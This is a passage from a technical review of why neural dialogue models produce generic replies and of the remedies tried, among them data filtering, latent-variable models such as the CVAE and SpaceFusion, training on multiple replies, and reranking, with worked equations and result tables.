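Word rarity is essentially the word entropy that Csaky and colleagues use. Vocabulary entropy is −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is a word's share of the generated text, so it falls when the output repeats the same words more often. If the logarithms are base 2, a value of 9.98 is equivalent to the variety of about 1,000 equally common words, and 4.46 to that of 22.

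The symptom does appear, and it gets worse with more shuffling. But shuffling adds noise rather than valid alternatives, because a random German sentence is a wrong translation, whereas "Me too" and "What type of cheese?" are both valid replies. At 100% shuffling, the English sentence gives no information about the German sentence paired with it, so the best the model can do is learn which German sentences are likely in general. In a real conversation, a message still gives some information about the reply, though not much.

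The effect is also small until the shuffling is complete. With half of the pairs mismatched, the output lost only about two percentage points of length. This is probably because the random partners are nearly all different, so none of them gains much probability and the correct translation remains the most probable. In conversations, however, stock phrases recur among the alternatives. The experiment therefore imitates the one-to-many property much better than the many-to-one property, which may matter more.

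One measurement by Wei and colleagues only partly supports this view. They tested how well the decoder's hidden state predicts the current position in the sentence, which could help a translation stop at the right length. The fit (R²) was 0.87 for translation and 0.17 for dialogue. Shuffling half of the translation pairs lowered the fit to 0.62, as expected, but it was 0.85 when all of them were shuffled, and they had no good explanation for this. They conclude only that the one-to-many property could be one cause of the problem.

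### Choosing words and putting them in order

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, approach the question mathematically. They split the probability of a reply T to a message S into two parts:

log p(T|S) = log p(W|S) + log p(T|W, S)

Here W is the unordered set of words in the reply. The model has to choose the right words and then order them correctly, and Wu and colleagues argue that conversational data interfere with both.

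Take word choice first, for a message with K acceptable replies. Wu and colleagues treat the words of a reply as independent of one another once the message is known. They add up the log probabilities over all K replies and apply Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average. Most words occur in only one of the replies, and the resulting limit on the word-choice term is

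log p(W|S) ≤ log(1/K)

With one acceptable reply (K = 1), the limit is 0, which allows a probability of 1. The probability can't exceed 0.1 with ten acceptable replies, or 0.01 with a hundred. Translation is close to the K = 1 case.

Under these assumptions, a model does best by giving each word a probability proportional to its frequency among the replies. Their example is the message "I would add Metropolis to the list", which has six replies about the film, its director, its artwork and so on. "Is", "a" and "film" each occur in three of the six replies, and "director" occurs in one. A model that chooses the frequent words will produce a vague reply about a film.

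For word order, they rewrite the remaining term as

log p(T|W, S) = log p(T|W) + log [p(S|T) / p(S|W)]

Only the last part involves the message. Wu and colleagues argue that it has little influence in dialogue, so this half of the training mostly teaches grammar. To reach this conclusion, they assume that word frequencies follow Zipf's law (a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank), that the number of messages paired with a generic reply grows in proportion to the size of the collection, and that any other reply is paired with exactly K messages.

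The independence assumption seems the hardest to accept. A real decoder chooses each word based on the words before it, so after "Fritz is really a good" it can give "director" a high probability, however rare the word is overall. The limit also applies to each acceptable reply separately and doesn't by itself rank a generic reply above them. K has to stand for the replies people could have given, since 70% of the messages in the paper's own training data had only one recorded reply. It also isn't obvious that the message should affect word order much once the words are chosen, even in translation.

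The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose doesn't depend on every step of this argument. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = −log p(T|S) + λ × max(0, log p(T⁻|S) − log p(T|S) + γ)

T⁻ is a reply drawn at random from the training data. The penalty is zero if the recorded reply's log probability exceeds the random reply's by at least the margin γ. In the paper, γ is 0.18 and λ is 0.1. For example, log probabilities of −2.0 for the recorded reply and −1.9 for the random one give a penalty of 0.1 × (0.18 + 0.1) = 0.028. A given generic reply is drawn more often than a given specific one, so training lowers the probability of generic replies the most. This resembles the discount in MMI, except that it applies during training.

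They tested the penalty on about six million message-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network. Three annotators sorted the replies to 100 messages into unusable, usable (including generic replies) and informative. ROUGE-1 measures a reply's similarity to the reference by counting shared words.

| Method | Unusable | Usable | Informative | ROUGE-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 52.5% | 20.5% | 27.0% | 4.97% | 0.285 |
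| Likelihood, then MMI | 51.9% | 19.9% | 28.2% | 3.96% | 0.312 |
| Latent variable model | 50.8% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 5.01% | 0.329 |
| Ranking penalty | 48.2% | 15.4% | 36.4% | 3.45% | 0.358 |
| Ranking penalty, then MMI | 47.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% | 3.43% | 0.345 |

The penalty produced more informative replies than any other method, but nearly half of its output was still unusable and training took about twice as long. ROUGE scores moved in the opposite direction from the annotators' judgments. Wu and colleagues point out that 68.7% of the matching words were among the 1,000 most frequent in the collection and that some reference replies were themselves generic, so a model can gain matches by giving generic replies.

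The penalty also lowered the model's perplexity from 110 to 86, which means it predicted recorded replies better, and this is the goal of plain likelihood training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better fit to the data rather than from a change of goal.

### Removing generic pairs from the data

A more direct approach is to delete the troublesome examples before training. Wu and colleagues considered keeping only one reply per message and decided against it, because it would make training harder and reduce the variety of replies. Csaky and colleagues remove a much smaller part of the data, which they select by entropy. For a reply t, they look at all the messages sᵢ that come before it in the data and compute

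H(t) = −Σ p(sᵢ|t) log₂ p(sᵢ|t)

where p(sᵢ|t) is the share of the reply's occurrences that follow message sᵢ. The same formula with the roles swapped gives the entropy of a message. These made-up cases show how it works:

| Occurrences of the reply | Messages before it | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Eight different ones | 3.00 |
| 3 | Three different ones | 1.58 |
| 3 | One message twice, another once | 0.92 |
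| 8 | The same one every time | 0 |

On DailyDialog the threshold was 1 bit, so the top two cases would be removed and the others kept. About 87% of the utterances in DailyDialog have an entropy of zero. The message with the highest entropy is "yes.", which occurs 173 times and has an entropy of 7.06 bits, close to the maximum of 7.43 for that many occurrences. "Thank you", "why?" and "here you are" come next.

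Csaky and colleagues trained a transformer on each filtered version and tested it on unfiltered conversations. The scores are again from the point in training where each model did best on held-out conversations.

| Pairs removed | Share of data | Words per reply | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.6 | 0.142 | 0.119 | 0.0290 | 0.149 |
| High-entropy reply | 7.0% | 10.9 | 0.161 | 0.146 | 0.0266 | 0.150 |
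| High-entropy message | 5.6% | 9.4 | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.0262 | 0.130 |
| Either | 12.2% | 9.8 | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.0247 | 0.138 |

Filtering by reply was meant to increase variety, but it raised BLEU, left distinct-2 almost unchanged and lowered distinct-1. This is partly because the replies were longer, and longer replies repeat more function words, which lowers distinct-n. With distinct-2 almost unchanged, the longer replies contained roughly 30% more different word pairs in total. Their length may also have raised BLEU by reducing the brevity penalty, since the human replies averaged 14.1 words.

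Filtering by message made most of these scores slightly worse. This counts against the idea that the one-to-many property causes the problem, since this filter removes the messages with the most varied recorded replies. Csaky and colleagues had expected the many-to-one property to be the less serious problem, but removing generic replies helped. The test isn't decisive, because the filter can only detect messages that recur word for word, such as "yes." An open question that is phrased in a new way each time has an entropy of zero and so stays in the data.

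To catch such variants, they also grouped similar sentences and computed the entropy of each group. One group contained versions of "How are you?" with many different names, but another contained more than 5,000 unrelated sentences. Overall, filtering by groups worked less well than exact matching.

The gains were less consistent on noisier data. Filtering by reply raised distinct-2 from 0.0010 to 0.0032 on film dialogue but lowered it from 0.0062 to 0.0046 on Twitter. Csaky and colleagues did not use human judges. Khayrallah and Sedoc's judges rated the filtered models more interesting but less coherent. Khayrallah and Sedoc also found that tuning the training settings reduced the preference for "I don't know" more than filtering did.

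Another option is to give some pairs less weight instead of deleting them. *Not All Dialogues are Created Equal* describes a second network that estimates how useful each training example is and multiplies the example's loss by that estimate. The dialogue model scored better on automatic metrics with this weighting.

### Adding information that narrows the choice

If a message alone leaves too many replies open, more information should close some of them off. "What do you do at weekends?" has countless answers, but far fewer if the model knows that the speaker is a retired teacher who keeps bees. Wei and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier turns and keywords had helped dialogue systems. In terms of entropy, extra information C can never increase the average uncertainty about the reply:

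H(T|S, C) ≤ H(T|S)

Other teams have given the model a persona, a mood, a topic or facts from a database. Csaky and colleagues note that most of these methods need conversations labeled with this information, and these are expensive and may be scarce.

Documents are one source that needs less labelling. *Conversing by Reading* (2019) pairs each of about 28,000 training conversations with a document that the model can draw on for its replies. Training gives more weight to examples in which the person's reply is close to the document, as measured by a metric such as BLEU, so a stock phrase unrelated to the document gets little weight.

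Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, avoid labels altogether. They change the score that beam search uses to choose a reply:

score = log p(T|S) + α × (similarity of topic) + β × (similarity of meaning)

Both similarities compare the reply with the message. The topics come from a statistical model that sorts the words of the training conversations into 50 topics and separates out function words. When a film character introduces himself as Han Solo, captain of the vessel, and asks who is in charge, MMI gives "I don't know sir sir", while the new score gives "I am captain Kirk commander of the ship".

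Human judges found that the method added content while keeping the replies about as plausible. But the topic and the meaning both come from the message, so the model learns nothing new about the speaker. The method only favors replies that stay on the subject, so it would penalize a good reply that changes it. Baheti and colleagues also set α and β by hand, using only 12 conversations.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning* (2026) measures the effect of context when large language models write entire conversations. When the prompt contained only a description of the scene, some of the conversations were identical. After information about the user and a sequence of actions were added, more than 70% of the conversations had a unique topic. The test measures only variety, but it isolates the effect of the extra information well because every conversation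 used the same scenario.

### Training on several replies per message

Zhao and Kawahara would rather show the model more of the acceptable replies. Their starting point is the difference between the loss that researchers use and the one they would like to use. The ideal loss for a message S covers every possible reply Tᵢ, weighted by the probability P that a person would give it:

ideal loss = −Σ P(Tᵢ|S) log p(Tᵢ|S)

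When a message has only one recorded reply, only one term remains, as if P were 1 for that reply and 0 for all others. Nobody knows the true values of P, so Zhao and Kawahara approximated them. They trained GPT-2, an early large language model, on DailyDialog and sampled up to 100 replies from it for each message. They then trained a smaller encoder-decoder on these replies instead of the recorded one. The quality score in the table is an automatic estimate of human ratings, from 1 to 5.

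| Replies per message | BLEU-2 | Embedding average | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 recorded | 6.46 | 60.80 | 3.42 |
| 1 generated | 6.62 | 61.96 | 3.61 |
| 5 generated | 7.13 | 62.43 | 3.82 |
| 20 generated | 7.38 | 62.53 | 3.87 |
| 100 generated | 7.28 | 62.22 | 3.89 |

Human judges agreed, rating 68.5% of the replies sensible after training on 100 generated replies, compared with 59.5% after training on the recorded one. They also rated 67% of the replies specific, up from 60%, so the replies became more specific without becoming less relevant. But about 40% of the gain in the quality score came from replacing one recorded reply with one generated reply, so that part can't be due to the number of replies. GPT-2's output may be easier to learn from.

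There is also a problem with the argument about the loss. Each recorded reply is in effect a random draw from what people would say, so over a large enough collection the one-reply loss averages out to the ideal one. A single reply per message makes training noisier without pointing it in the wrong direction. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, quantify the noise for language models in general. With N messages and K replies to each, the variance of the measured loss is

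V(messages)/N + V(replies)/(N × K)

V(messages) is the variation in the loss between messages, and V(replies) is the variation between replies to the same message. If they are 1 and 4, one reply per message gives a variance of 5/N, four replies give 2/N, and no number of replies can bring it below 1/N. For a fixed budget, the best number of replies is

K = √[V(replies)/V(messages) × (cost of a message)/(cost of a reply)]

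In the same example, if a new message costs nine times as much as another reply, the best number of replies per message is √(4 × 9) = 6. Amin and colleagues found that collecting more replies per message helped most when replies vary a lot and few messages are similar. A large collection with many near-duplicate messages already contains several replies to essentially the same message.

The subtitle model of Li and colleagues had 20 million training pairs and still tended to answer "I don't know". This limits how much the one-to-many property can explain, because a collection that large should have fixed the problem if the only cause were too few replies per message. Better estimates of reply probabilities don't help if the most probable reply is itself generic.

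Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, instead use multiple replies to teach a model to write a varied set in one go. They took 500 conversations from DailyDialog and collected a reply to each from five different language models, correcting the poor ones by hand. They then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to write all five. Human judges counted 4.53 different meanings per set of five, compared with 2.33 when the untrained model answered the same message five times. The replies remained about as coherent. However, asking the untrained model for one reply at a time, each different from the ones before, gave 4.58. With the right instruction, the model could therefore produce this variety without new training data.

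### Variety in newer training data

Language models now write much of the dialogue data used to train other models, so their repetitiveness can become a fault in the data. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) reports that repeatedly asking a model for a realistic conversation often gives similar results. The project, which generates German conversations with patients, therefore varies the prompt. Seven conversation types, seven styles, nine patient profiles, three levels of health literacy, six discourse structures and five settings allow 39,690 combinations, before counting dialects and small talk.

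Variety can also come from real text. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrites existing examples to remove toxic content. The rewritten set was much more varied than a set of purely synthetic conversations and slightly more varied than the original. *ProKG-Dial* (2025) removes near-duplicates after generation by comparing the embeddings of whole conversations and the facts they mention.

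For existing collections, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, offer a successor to entropy filtering. They average the embeddings of a user's messages and sort the conversations into 1,000 groups. Within each group they pick conversations one by one, using

0.5 × (similarity to the group's centre) − 0.5 × (highest similarity to a conversation already picked)

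This keeps a few common patterns from filling the training set. A further step is to favor conversations whose answers stay on the subject and keep adding new names and facts.

Llama 3 scored 8.16 out of 10 on one benchmark after training on 10,000 conversations chosen this way. It scored 8.09 after training on all the data, 8.00 after training on a random 10,000 and 8.04 with no further training. On another benchmark, the model without further training did as well or better on three of the four measures. The scores on these benchmarks reflect helpfulness, relevance and closeness to reference answers, but not whether the replies became less generic.

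A varied training set may not be enough to produce varied replies. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm across several models that training on example answers narrows the range of what a model generates. They attribute this partly to the model forgetting what it learned earlier and partly to its neglect of rare patterns in the examples, which means that training can miss variety that is present in the data. They therefore propose a new loss function, which increased diversity while keeping the quality of the answers high.

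## The view that models need a way to represent several replies

Better data may not help much if the model has no good way to represent several replies to the same message. A standard encoder-decoder turns the message into a summary and then picks words without first choosing what kind of reply to give, so whether it accepts or declines an invitation depends on which words it picks. Critics of this design argue that it blends the possible replies, making a noncommittal reply the most probable.

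Suppose, for example, that someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and that 35% of people would accept, 35% would decline and 30% would say "I don't know". If there are seven equally common ways to accept and seven to decline, each of those replies has a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for "I don't know". A search for the most probable reply will therefore always return "I don't know". But if the model first draws a kind of reply with these probabilities and then looks for the best wording of that kind, it will return "I don't know" 30% of the time.

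A latent variable, written z, makes this first choice explicit. The probability of a reply T to a message S becomes a sum over the possible choices:

p(T|S) = Σ p(z|S) × p(T|z, S)

This argument is incomplete, because a standard decoder that sampled its words from the same probabilities would also say "I don't know" 30% of the time. Word-by-word probabilities can represent any mix of replies, so the argument for a latent variable has to be that decoders learn the mix badly in practice.

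Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, give two reasons to expect a model that generates replies word by word to handle local wording better than the reply as a whole. First, a randomly chosen word must fit the words just before it but is only weakly linked to much later ones, so the randomness mostly varies the local wording. Second, the decoder's hidden state must both predict the next word and keep the whole reply coherent, and training favours the short-term goal because the error signal fades over long distances. Their model therefore samples a latent variable before generating each utterance, to represent features such as its topic or sentiment.

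The results on Twitter were mixed. Judges preferred the new model to the same model without the latent variable by 42% to 32% in short conversations and by 42% to 29% in long ones. Against a simpler recurrent network, it won by 42% to 37% in long conversations but lost by 32% to 43% in short ones.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Zhao and colleagues developed the idea into a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). In their model, z is a list of 200 numbers, and three networks work with it:

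- The prior network reads the conversation so far and outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for z, written p(z|S).
- The recognition network reads the recorded reply as well and outputs a second Gaussian, q(z|S, T), called the posterior. It operates only during training.
- The decoder writes the reply from the conversation and a value of z.

During training, the recognition network computes a posterior over z from the recorded reply, and the decoder learns to reproduce the reply from a z drawn from that posterior. In use there is no recorded reply, so z is drawn from the prior. Drawing several values of z gives several replies, even with greedy search.

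Computing p(T|S) exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible z, which is impractical. Training maximises a lower bound instead:

log p(T|S) ≥ average of log p(T|z, S) − KL(q(z|S, T) ‖ p(z|S))

The average is over values of z drawn from the posterior. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If z is a single number with a variance of 1 under both distributions, a posterior mean of 2 and a prior mean of 0 give a KL of 2²/2 = 2. The first term rewards values of z that help to reproduce the reply. The second term keeps the posterior close to the prior, so that the values of z drawn when the model generates replies resemble those used to train the decoder.

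### Why the decoder ignores the variable

The KL term can also lead the model to stop using z. The term is zero if the recognition network ignores the reply and copies the prior. In the example above, where the term is 2, using z improves the objective only if it makes the reply more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Early in training it can't, because the decoder hasn't yet learned to use z. The decoder also receives the correct previous words during training, which already make the next one much easier to predict. So z turns into noise, the decoder learns to disregard it, and the model becomes an ordinary encoder-decoder.

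One remedy is KL annealing, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced in 2015. The weight on the KL term starts at 0 and rises gradually to 1, so the decoder can learn to use z before the full penalty applies.

Zhao and colleagues added a bag-of-words loss. A small extra network has to predict which words the reply contains, in no particular order, from z and the conversation. It can't see the previous words, so z has to carry information about the reply as a whole. Training then maximises

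lower bound + average of Σ log p(w|z, S)

where the sum runs over the words w of the reply. They tested both remedies on a simpler task, modelling single sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text.

| Training | Perplexity when reproducing sentences | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 122.0 | 0.05 |
| KL annealing | 111.5 | 2.02 |
| Bag-of-words loss | 97.7 | 7.41 |
| Both | 73.0 | 15.94 |

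With standard training, the KL divergence was almost zero, so the latent variable z carried hardly any information. Annealing alone worked only temporarily, and the model stopped using z again once the KL weight reached 1. With the bag-of-words loss, it kept using z.

The perplexities make the models that use z look better than they are, because z comes from a network that has seen the sentence. Between the top and bottom rows, the log probability improves by about 0.51 per word while the KL rises by 15.9. If the KL is per sentence, the improvement outweighs the increase in KL only in sentences of more than about 31 words. For shorter sentences, ignoring z would give a better lower bound. The bag-of-words loss therefore changes the goal of training, much as the methods based on mutual information do, rather than only helping training reach its original goal.

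### Precision and recall on Switchboard

Zhao and colleagues tested the CVAE on Switchboard, a set of 2,400 telephone conversations on assigned topics. They wanted to know whether its replies covered the range of acceptable ones, which a comparison with a single reference can't show. They therefore gathered several references per message, partly with an automatic filter, and adapted two measures:

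- precision = the average, over the generated replies, of the similarity to the closest reference
- recall = the average, over the references, of the similarity to the closest generated reply

Suppose the reference replies to "Are you coming tonight?" are a yes, a no and "What time?", and similarity is 1 for two replies with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. A model that generates three yeses has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33. One that generates a yes, a no and an irrelevant remark has a precision and recall of 0.67.

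The baseline was an encoder-decoder that sampled its words. The CVAE sampled only z and then chose its words by greedy search. A third model, kgCVAE, also predicted a dialogue act for each reply, such as a statement or a yes-answer, and passed this label to the decoder. In the last two columns, similarity is 1 if two replies have the same dialogue act and 0 otherwise.

| Model | BLEU-1 precision | BLEU-1 recall | BLEU-4 precision | BLEU-4 recall | Act precision | Act recall |
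|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.405 | 0.336 | 0.226 | 0.215 | 0.736 | 0.514 |
| CVAE | 0.372 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.248 | 0.704 | 0.604 |
| kgCVAE | 0.412 | 0.411 | 0.262 | 0.272 | 0.721 | 0.598 |

The CVAE covered more of the references, but its individual replies matched them slightly less closely. Recall improved most for messages whose references contained many different dialogue acts, as expected from the one-to-many property, while precision fell most where few kinds of reply were acceptable. With dialogue-act labels, both BLEU scores rose, but act precision remained below the baseline.

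The evaluation included no human ratings, and the published examples are uneven. When the question was whether people recycle much in Georgia, the baseline produced "I'm not sure" and an irrelevant remark about being a graduate student. The kgCVAE's replies included "pardon" and "okay I am sure about a recycling center". These two replies perform different dialogue acts, but "pardon" is as generic as "I don't know".

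### SpaceFusion

In *Jointly Optimizing Diversity and Relevance in Neural Response Generation*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2019) suspect that the Gaussian causes the loss of precision. Frequent replies, which are often dull, end up near its centre. To get a more interesting reply, the model has to sample further out, where replies are rarer and more likely to be irrelevant.

They offer this as one possible reason but don't test it directly. The explanation also fits a Gaussian in one or two dimensions better than one in 200. With 200 independent numbers, nearly every draw lies about √200, or 14, standard deviations from the centre, so the model would hardly ever produce the dull replies at the centre unless only a few of the numbers affected the reply.

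Their alternative, SpaceFusion, treats replies as points in a space. One encoder maps the message to a predicted point, and a second maps the recorded reply to a target point. The same decoder has to produce the reply from either point. The two encoders can still place their points in separate regions with a gap between them, so SpaceFusion adds two losses to organise the space.

The interpolation loss picks a random point on the line between the predicted point and the target, and trains the decoder to produce the recorded reply from there:

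interpolation loss = −(1/|T|) × log p(T | u × predicted point + (1 − u) × target point)

where |T| is the number of words in the reply and u is a random number between 0 and 1. This pushes different replies to the same message in different directions. If "Yes I do" and "No I don't" lay in the same direction, the decoder would have to produce both from the same points along the way.

The fusion loss pulls each predicted point towards its target and spreads everything else out:

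fusion loss = (average distance from predicted points to their own targets) − (average distance between predicted points of different messages) − (average distance between targets of different replies)

To generate a reply, the model takes a step of fixed length in a random direction from the predicted point, then decodes greedily. Distance from the predicted point is meant to correspond to relevance, and direction to diversity. For the message "Anyone want to start this game?", the predicted point decodes to "I would love to play this game". About a fifth of the way from there towards "No I don't", the decoder produces "I am not interested", and about a third of the way towards "when?" it produces "When is it?" When the model was trained without the two losses, points on the way to "Yes I do" produced ungrammatical or unrelated text.

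Gao and colleagues also measured the angles between the directions of different references for the same message. The average cosine was 0.38 (about 68 degrees) with the two losses and 0.95 (about 18 degrees) without them. Direction therefore does separate replies, but the evidence on distance is weaker because it comes from how smoothly the probability of a reference changes along the line, not from people's judgments of relevance.

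They tested the model on Switchboard and on Reddit discussions with an average of 24 references per message. The scores are BLEU-4, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Switchboard precision | Switchboard recall | Reddit precision | Reddit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceFusion | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| CVAE with bag-of-words loss | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Shared decoder only | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
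| Encoder-decoder with sampling | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

SpaceFusion had the best scores on both measures and both datasets, with about a fifth as many parameters as the CVAE, but all the scores are tiny. Zhao and colleagues measured a much higher precision for the CVAE on Switchboard, 22.3 on the same scale, probably because they smoothed BLEU differently. The table also doesn't show the loss of precision that SpaceFusion was meant to fix, since the CVAE has higher precision than plain sampling on both datasets.

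Three annotators then rated the top-ranked reply to each of 500 Reddit messages from 1 to 5.

| Source of the replies | Relevance | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceFusion | 2.72 | 2.53 |
| Encoder-decoder with sampling | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| CVAE with bag-of-words loss | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| Shared decoder only | 2.34 | 2.14 |
| People | 3.59 | 3.41 |

SpaceFusion was again the highest-rated model, but its lead over plain sampling was small compared with the gap between it and human replies. The CVAE was rated slightly below plain sampling, and the model with only a shared decoder dropped to last place. Gao and colleagues treat interest as an estimate of diversity because the two often go together. But the annotators saw only one reply per message, so they couldn't judge whether SpaceFusion gives more varied replies to the same message.

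In *OPTIMUS*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) built a much larger latent-variable model from the pre-trained language models BERT and GPT-2, and used a SpaceFusion-style loss for dialogue. On DailyDialog, its recall was 0.362 and its precision 0.313, compared with 0.265 and 0.222 for a CVAE and 0.232 on both measures for a plain encoder-decoder. The other models lacked this pre-training, so the latent variable may not explain all of the improvement. The paper acknowledges that practitioners rarely used latent-variable models by then, because BERT and GPT did so well without them.

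### Whether the variable only adds randomness

Jiang and de Rijke accept that latent variables make replies more diverse, but object that the diversity comes from drawing z at random. The underlying encoder-decoder still assigns higher probability to the same dull replies, so they think the method bypasses the problem.

The Switchboard comparison partly addresses this. The baseline sampled its words, so both models had a source of randomness, but the CVAE still covered more kinds of reply, so it matters where the randomness enters. Zhao and colleagues also found that the recognition network grouped replies by dialogue act and length, which it couldn't have done if z were only noise.

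A more direct test is to remove the randomness. In *Mixture of Decoders for Diverse Dialog Response Generation*, Du (2026) argues that encoder-decoders learn a distribution with a single peak at the dull replies. His model has several decoders, one for each kind of reply, and a Gaussian latent variable for each word. To generate a reply without any random draws, it fixes the Gaussian variables at their average values and runs a beam search with every decoder. All the decoders then score all the candidates, and the model chooses the one with the highest weighted total.

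Du used an older kind of recurrent network and a dataset of chats between people with assigned personas. With three decoders, the generated replies contained 2,106 different word pairs, compared with 931 for a plain encoder-decoder. They were also 38% longer than the plain model's, which accounts for part of the increase, and some were repetitive. But a single decoder with Gaussian variables produced 1,559 different pairs, even though its replies were shorter than the plain model's. Randomness in decoding can't explain these gains. People's replies contained 44,376 different pairs, so most of the gap between the models and people remained.

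Du's decoders had a problem similar to the one Zhao and colleagues had with z. Sometimes one decoder learned faster than the others and dominated training, and sometimes the choice of decoder hardly depended on the conversation. So he sorted the training replies into topics automatically and used the topics as labels. He also assigned dull replies to one decoder and kept them out of the others' training data, which amounts to filtering.

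The labels made the replies to each message much more varied, and without them the decoders specialised only a little. Du scored the five replies to each message against one another with BLEU, where a lower score means more variety. The score was 0.58 for the plain model, 0.46 for several decoders without labels and 0.22 for several decoders with labels.

### Writing several replies and choosing one

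Lee and colleagues consider latent variables impractical for large language models because the extra networks have to train together with the language model. That takes a lot of computation at that size, and companies keep the parameters of many leading models secret. Lee and colleagues still represent several replies, but in plain text. A language model writes five different replies, and a second model picks the one people would probably like best.

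Their corpus, o2mDial, consists of the 500 DailyDialog conversations described earlier, each with five replies, and another 100 conversations for testing. Annotators compared all ten pairs of replies in each set and marked which reply in each pair they would prefer from a conversation partner. Lee and colleagues used these choices to adjust an existing preference model, which gives each reply a score. The best version was trained only on the half of the data on which the original preference model had performed worst.

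In the main experiment, the language model wrote its five replies using the one-at-a-time instruction described earlier. The table compares its results on DailyDialog with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model from OpenAI. The coherence score comes from a judge model, which checks whether each reply fits the conversation.

| Language model | Final reply | distinct-2 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
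| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | Written directly | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| | Random choice from five | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| | Preferred choice from five | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Written directly | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| | Random choice from five | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| | Preferred choice from five | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | Written directly | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| | Random choice from five | 0.77 | 0.80 |
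| | Preferred choice from five | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Written directly | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Picking the final reply at random from the five was enough to produce most of the added variety. For the two Llama 2 models, random picking reduced coherence somewhat, and choosing by preference more than recovered the loss. Some of the difference between the directly written replies and the random picks may be due to the prompt, which contained worked examples only when the model wrote five replies. The method also requires five runs of the language model and a selection step for every reply.

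Five native English speakers compared the preferred choice with the directly written reply and said which partner they would rather talk to. The preferred choice won by 85% to 6% for TinyLlama, 74% to 8% for the 7-billion model and 50% to 17% for the 13-billion model. The benefit therefore shrank as the models got larger. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 13-billion model won by 37% to 23%, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Many of the chosen replies ended with a question to the other speaker, a pattern that also appeared in the 2016 reinforcement learning system.

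How varied a set of replies is depends on what counts as a different reply. In one o2mDial conversation, someone announces discount tickets for a honeymoon but doesn't say where, and the five replies suggest the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii. The replies differ in meaning, but they would score low for variety on Zhao and colleagues' dialogue-act measure because they all guess a destination.

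### Later work

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which a language model writes several answers at once with a probability for each, and the computer then draws one according to those probabilities. Lee and colleagues' sets of five don't include probabilities. Verbalized sampling resembles drawing a z from the prior, except that the options and their probabilities are in plain text.

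Models may not need to state probabilities to produce varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions that have many answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92.4% of the possibilities for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 89.3% for verbalized sampling. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.8% and 77.6%. Conversation is a different task, but Lee and colleagues' results with prompts suggest the same conclusion.

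Selection can also reduce variety if it always favours the most typical candidate. DivPO, a method in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), therefore keeps good but rare answers when choosing training examples. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no retraining and instead generates several outputs for each input, then reweights them to increase variety while staying close to the model's own probabilities.

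Recent models still use latent variables. *V-VAE* (2025) uses them for human-like chat and gives each part of z a defined meaning, such as talking style or personal attributes. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) adds random latent variables to the decoder-only design of current language models and trains them with a variational method, as in CVAE. The Decoder's *Meta's Free Transformer introduces a new approach to LLM decision-making* explains the purpose with film reviews. In a standard model, whether a review is positive is determined only as the words are generated, while in the Free Transformer it can be determined before the first word. The reported gains are mainly in programming and mathematics, so they don't yet show that the design makes conversation less generic.

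## The view that word probabilities are badly learned

A model can represent several possible replies without a latent variable if its word-by-word probabilities are right. Some researchers think ordinary training gets these probabilities wrong, giving "I don't know" more probability than the training conversations justify. If so, reranking the replies or changing the search method would hide the error without correcting it, which is why Khayrallah and Sedoc want to correct it before decoding.

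Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) make this case for language models in general in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*. They see two flaws in likelihood training. First, it rewards a good fit across the whole vocabulary and puts little weight on which word is most probable, although greedy and beam search depend on this. Second, it only trains the model to predict the next word of a human text, so nothing corrects the errors that build up when the model continues its own output.

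Part of their evidence is that, on held-out text, their model's top choices for the next word included about 11,600 different words, while the words people had actually written included 18,900. But this doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. Suppose "the" is the most likely next word in 1,000 places, with a probability of 0.2 in each. A model with exactly the right probabilities would have "the" as its top choice all 1,000 times, while people would write it about 200 times.

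### Over-confidence

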